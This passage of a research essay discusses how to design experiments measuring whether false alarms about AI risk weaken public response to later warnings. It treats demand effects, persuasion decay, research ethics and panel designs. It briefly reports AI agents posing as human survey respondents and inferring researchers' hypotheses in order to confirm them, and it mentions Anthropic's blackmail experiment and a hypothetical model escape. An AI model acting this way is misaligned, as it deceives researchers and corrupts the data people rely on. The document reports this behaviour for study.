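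Another version could leave out the verdict and say only that two years have passed and no model has escaped its developer's control. Some evidence suggests that people would hold this against the warner. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people and finds that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. Their fear seems well founded, since participants in one study, including judges and lawyers, considered a warning less justifiable when the disaster didn't occur. People trusted a mistaken warner more if she had said how likely the disaster was. None of these results shows how people respond to the same warner's next warning, which the version without a verdict would test.

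Researchers could also vary whether the first warning gives a date, a probability or neither. One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that a warner who gives no timetable is safer because nobody can prove her wrong. Another replied that listeners treat such a warner as useless from the start. Both could be right, because a vague warning might have little credibility to lose when nothing happens. In that case, the difference between the groups with and without a new warning would be small both before and after the failure.

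The essay proposes judging warners by their records instead of by single outcomes. Some participants could therefore read that a research group had given 20 warnings, each with a 5% chance of disaster, and that none of the disasters had happened. If the risks were independent, a group whose probabilities were exactly right would have such a record 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Participants who heavily discount the group's next warning would be overreacting, because the record is only weak evidence of exaggeration.

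## How far would the result of such an experiment hold outside the survey?

If an experiment showed that one false alarm weakens the response to the next warning, the same would probably happen outside the survey, but the size of the effect could be very different. People in late 2026 have already heard many AI warnings and dismissals, so an experiment might find only a small effect because most of the weakening has already happened. An effect measured minutes after reading may also fade within weeks. There is less evidence for the common worry that participants simply give the answers researchers want.

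### Guessing the purpose of the study

A participant who reads a warning, learns that it was false and then reads another can easily guess that the study is about crying wolf. If she wants to help the researchers, she may say that the new warning doesn't worry her. A participant who sees only one warning gets no such hint, so a demand effect could look like a cry-wolf effect.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people help researchers by giving the answers they seem to expect. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, participants chose between news stories. Some read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, while others read the opposite prediction. On average, being told the hypothesis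 didn't change the results. Inattention may be part of the reason, since many people could not pick the hypothesis from a list afterwards.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but made no detectable difference in two samples from the survey firm Qualtrics. Some people can evidently change their answers to fit a hypothesis, but they rarely do so without payment.

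Other studies find somewhat larger effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. The cues shifted answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants thought the researchers wanted and used their responses to estimate how far such beliefs could distort results. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks.

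On the 0-to-10 concern scale in the earlier example, 0.13 standard deviations is about 0.3 points, not far below the cry-wolf effect of 0.4. But if participants exaggerate their response to every new warning by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Only a difference in demand between the groups can distort the result. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* suggests that such a difference could matter in a large study. When its researchers pushed participants in opposite directions in the two conditions they were comparing, they never reversed a real effect, but they did create some false positives in larger online samples when the true effect was zero.

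Researchers could tell a random half of participants that they expect a false alarm to weaken the response, and tell the other half that they expect it to strengthen the response. But with 4,900 participants in total, this check would reliably detect a gap between the halves only if it were at least about 0.8 points, twice the cry-wolf effect. A cheaper option would be to show the new warning a week later, in a survey that also asks about other subjects, so that fewer people connect it with the false alarm. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

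### People who have already heard the warnings

The control group reads no earlier warning in the survey, but its members have probably seen several elsewhere. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged.

By then, campaigners had been paying popular video makers to spread similar warnings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid YouTube collaboration with the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment did poorly at first, then reached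 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he found in the company's paper.

The public has also heard AI warnings dismissed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call such campaigners "doomers", and that David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative feeling about AI. So many participants will already think that at least one AI warning was false or exaggerated.

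Bayes' rule shows how this could hide a cry-wolf effect. In the earlier example, a listener's first false alarm lowered her response to the next warning by 15 percentage points. Three false alarms brought her estimate down to about 25%, and a fourth would lower it only to 22%. If an experiment gave her the fourth, it might miss the 3-point drop, even though the first three had already greatly reduced her trust.

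A null result could mean that false alarms do no harm, or that earlier ones have already done most of the harm. To help tell which, researchers should ask participants before the experiment which AI warnings they remember and how they think those turned out. If the effect is large among people who remember no warnings and absent among people who remember several, the second explanation is a good one, though not proven, because people who follow AI news also differ in other ways.

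Another check would be to show new participants the extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used in 2024. A much smaller effect than in the original experiment would be consistent with saturation, though people may also have become more worried because AI has improved.

Real news also reaches people unevenly. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* compared a survey experiment on facts about Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, with real news coverage of the same facts. Outside the survey, only two groups learned roughly as much as the participants had: people whose chosen news source had reported the facts, and people who had been uncertain about them from the start. The results of an experiment on AI warnings may likewise apply to people who hear about a false alarm and have no firm view, rather than to the public as a whole.

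### How quickly persuasion fades

Most experiments measure opinions soon after a brief message. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed a decade of studies in one leading journal and found that the median exposure to a persuasive message lasted 101 seconds.

The effect of a single message can fade quickly. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who read one or three messages about climate change. After a week, 32% of the effect of one message remained, compared with 83% for three. Repetition did not make the initial effect larger, and its advantage had gone by eight weeks, when only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded.

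Some messages have effects that last a month or more. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports some effects of climate advertising 229 days after the campaigns started. But the advertising study did not use full random assignment, and an advertising campaign can reach the same person many times.

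If a cry-wolf effect of 0.4 points faded to 32% of its size in a week, 0.13 points would remain. Researchers would then need nearly 12,000 people in each group to detect it, instead of 1,225. Distrust of a source may fade more slowly than a change in opinion about a policy, because a company's name can remind people of its mistake. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI developers.

Critics can also remind people of a false alarm whenever a new warning appears. Rafkin and colleagues similarly reminded participants of President Trump's earlier reassurance, and the 83% figure suggests that repetition can preserve an effect for at least a week. An experiment that mentions the false alarm once may therefore understate its effect in a long public argument.

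The cry-wolf effect could also be smaller outside the survey, where people see competing messages. In an experiment with 2,167 people, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* found that a message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimate of expert agreement by about 20 percentage points, but a message disputing the consensus cancelled the gain. Ethan Porter, who studied news articles about climate science, similarly calls the gains in accuracy "fleeting" in GW Today's *Study* and says that articles casting doubt on the science almost eliminate them.

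Suppose a new AI warning raises concern by 0.8 points among people who saw no false alarm and by 0.4 among those who did. If critics' replies cut each increase by three quarters, the warning raises concern by 0.2 and 0.1 points, and the cry-wolf effect shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. The false alarm matters less in this case because the warning itself has less effect. But a false alarm might make the critics' replies more convincing, which could increase the cry-wolf effect. Researchers could test which happens by adding a rebuttal to the new warning for a random half of participants.

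### Opinions and acts

A change in belief often has little effect on what people do. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* found that information about the scientific consensus changed beliefs in the short run but didn't raise support for policy action or donations of real money.

In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read either one of 60 articles about climate change or an article on an unrelated topic. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations, but an index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and donations rose by only 0.07. If the index is a simple average of the four standardised outcomes, the other three rose by an average of about 0.02 standard deviations. A false alarm that weakens a warning may therefore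 change beliefs much more than actions.

Survey answers are an even weaker guide to votes, because voters weigh many issues at once. Suppose a discredited warning lowers support for an AI regulator from 70% to 65%, and 2% of the people who change their minds also change their vote. Vote shares would then move by 0.1 percentage points. To measure how much weight people give to AI, researchers could ask them to choose between invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes, health care and immigration. They could then test whether a discredited warning makes a candidate's position on AI matter less.

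Stated support may still influence policy without changing votes. Politicians read polls, and a drop in support from 70% to 65% could make a bill look less urgent, particularly if industry groups publicise the drop. In that case, survey answers are a reasonable measure of what politicians will see, even though they poorly predict what respondents will do.

### Who answers online surveys

Most experiments on AI messages recruit respondents online, and some of these may be computer programs. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to samples from seven online platforms. They used five tests that AI programs often fail but people rarely do, such as checks for inhumanly regular typing. Of the in-person respondents, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6% on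 Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

These figures don't directly count programs, because a person who pastes in text can also fail. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* surveyed 5,200 respondents and found AI agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. It concludes that careless or dishonest people are a bigger problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect. Prolific's involvement is a good reason for caution about the exact figures, but Zhang and colleagues also found that Prolific did best and Mechanical Turk worst.

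Participants can also have AI write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of this in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, in small surveys with 250 participants in total.

If 41% of participants gave answers that had nothing to do with the messages, a cry-wolf effect of 0.4 points would shrink to 0.24, and detecting it would take almost three times as many people. Programs that guess the hypothesis would instead inflate the effect. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) shows that an AI respondent can infer what a researcher expects and give answers that confirm it. If 6% of responses came from programs that imitated a 3-point cry-wolf effect, the survey would show an average effect of 0.18 points even if no human had reacted.

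Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that just because a program can complete one survey doesn't mean many programs get past the identity and behaviour checks on established panels. This is a fair point about how common such programs are, though one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Even a modest number could matter in a study of AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. The Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 after they removed responses that failed the tests.

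Researchers should therefore use a platform with good identity checks, include detection tests they have first tried on people in person, and decide before collecting data which responses to exclude.

### Officials and researchers

If a company reports that its model tried to escape, the first people to act may be a few officials, safety researchers and engineers at other companies, and their reactions may matter more than the public's. They can examine the original report or call the developer, while most survey participants rely on a summary. An unfair accusation of hype might influence these readers for less time, but they might judge a real error more harshly.

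Coppock and colleagues found that opinion articles shifted the views of both a general sample and a sample of elites. But the machine learning experts in Field's study barely changed their views after reading about AI risk. Neither study shows how elites or experts react to a second warning after a false alarm.

It would also be hard to recruit enough officials. With 400 of them split between four groups, an experiment would reliably detect only a cry-wolf effect of at least 1.4 points. That is larger than the entire 0.8-point response to a warning in the earlier example, so the experiment would reliably detect only a strong backlash. Researchers could get more information from each official by asking them to rate ten short warnings from sources with different records. But the officials would then see many records side by side and could easily guess what the study was about.

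### Is it ethical to discredit a warning?

If researchers wrongly told participants that a real safety finding was false, they could cause the harm they wanted to study. Participants might ignore the finding, distrust the company that published it and repeat the false claim to others.

Dolan (2018), in *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time*, reports on research that gave people false information about how they had answered a political survey. This brief deception changed their attitudes, and the change could last. Telling people that an AI test was fraudulent is a different kind of deception, but there is no good reason to assume that its effects would wear off on their own.

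The usual remedy is debriefing, in which researchers tell participants the truth at the end. Evidence on the continued influence effect suggests that this may not fully undo a false claim. In a long study, researchers also cannot debrief people until the last survey without spoiling the experiment. If 60% of participants return for a follow-up, about 2,450 people in the 14-group design would read the false retraction and not return to learn the truth. Researchers should therefore send the debriefing to everyone they recruited, including those who dropped out.

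Fictional cases avoid most of this harm. An invented developer has no reputation to lose, and researchers can say from the start that the story is made up. Mummolo and Peterson told participants in their news experiment that the stories were "hypothetical (not real)" and still found effects close to those in earlier research. They also argue that researchers often don't need deception to prevent demand effects. But people may forgive an imaginary company more easily than a real one, because its mistake harmed nobody.

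Researchers can study a real company without lying to participants if a developer has published an alarming result and later withdrawn it. All participants could read about the original result, and a random half could also read about the retraction. Within each half, the researchers could then randomly choose who sees a new warning. At the end, they would have to tell the participants who had not read about the retraction that it happened. This design is less controlled than the fictional version because some people will already know the story, and a single retraction may be unusual. It is still the better choice when a suitable case exists, because participants learn only true things and the result applies to a mistake that someone really made.

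Researchers should not treat a disputed finding as a retracted one. For example, they could truthfully report that Sacks called Anthropic's blackmail study misleading, but not that anyone had shown its result to be false.

### Panels and surveys during real events

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, so it can record their views before and after a real warning is debunked. Researchers could compare people who heard about the debunking with people who did not. Suppose that trust in the developer falls from 6.0 to 5.2 among those who heard and from 5.5 to 5.3 among those who didn't. The estimated effect of hearing is then:

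(5.2 − 6.0) − (5.3 − 5.5) = −0.6

This calculation assumes that trust would have fallen by the same 0.2 points in both groups if nobody had heard the news. That is doubtful, since people who hear about a debunked AI test probably read other AI stories too. Researchers can check whether the two groups' answers changed in parallel during the months before the event. They also have to start the panel before they know which warning will fail.

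A cheaper option is to use a survey that happens to be under way when news breaks, and compare people interviewed just before the news with people interviewed just after it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* when this comparison can reveal a causal effect. The event must come as a surprise, no other event can affect the answers at the same time, and the people interviewed before and after must be alike.

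All three conditions are hard to meet for AI. Critics may attack a finding for weeks before its developer withdraws it, so the retraction surprises few people who follow the subject. Important AI news also appears almost daily. The UCLA thesis *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* adds that if interviewers move between regions, the people interviewed before and after an event may live in different places, and a regional difference can look like an effect of the news.

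Comparing survey answers from before and after an event often produces false positives. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* ran more than 45 million tests on data from 40 countries, looking for the effects of events that had not occurred. The standard methods found a significant effect in more than 10% of tests, compared with the expected 5%. Researchers studying a debunked AI warning should therefore repeat their analysis on many ordinary dates and see how often it finds an effect at least as large as the original one.

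Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, proposes combining unexpected events with panel data. This removes stable differences between the people interviewed before the event and those interviewed after it, such as where they live, but not the effect of other news in the same week.

A panel or an interrupted survey can measure a cry-wolf effect only if it also records how people respond to the next warning. To do that, researchers could run a survey every week and show the same invented warning to a random half of respondents. If a real warning is debunked, they can compare how much the invented warning raises concern before and after the debunking. Random assignment gives a sound estimate of the response in each period, and the false alarm is a real one, with the coverage and argument that an invented story lacks.

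The weekly survey would need about 4,900 responses to detect a loss of 0.4 points, or 350 a week for seven weeks before the debunking and seven weeks after it. By the end, the effect might have faded, and other AI news would probably have changed people's views. A larger survey over two or three weeks would partly avoid these problems, but only if enough people heard about the debunking. If one person in five did and lost 0.4 points of response, the average loss would be 0.08 points, and detecting it would take about 30,600 people in each of the four groups.
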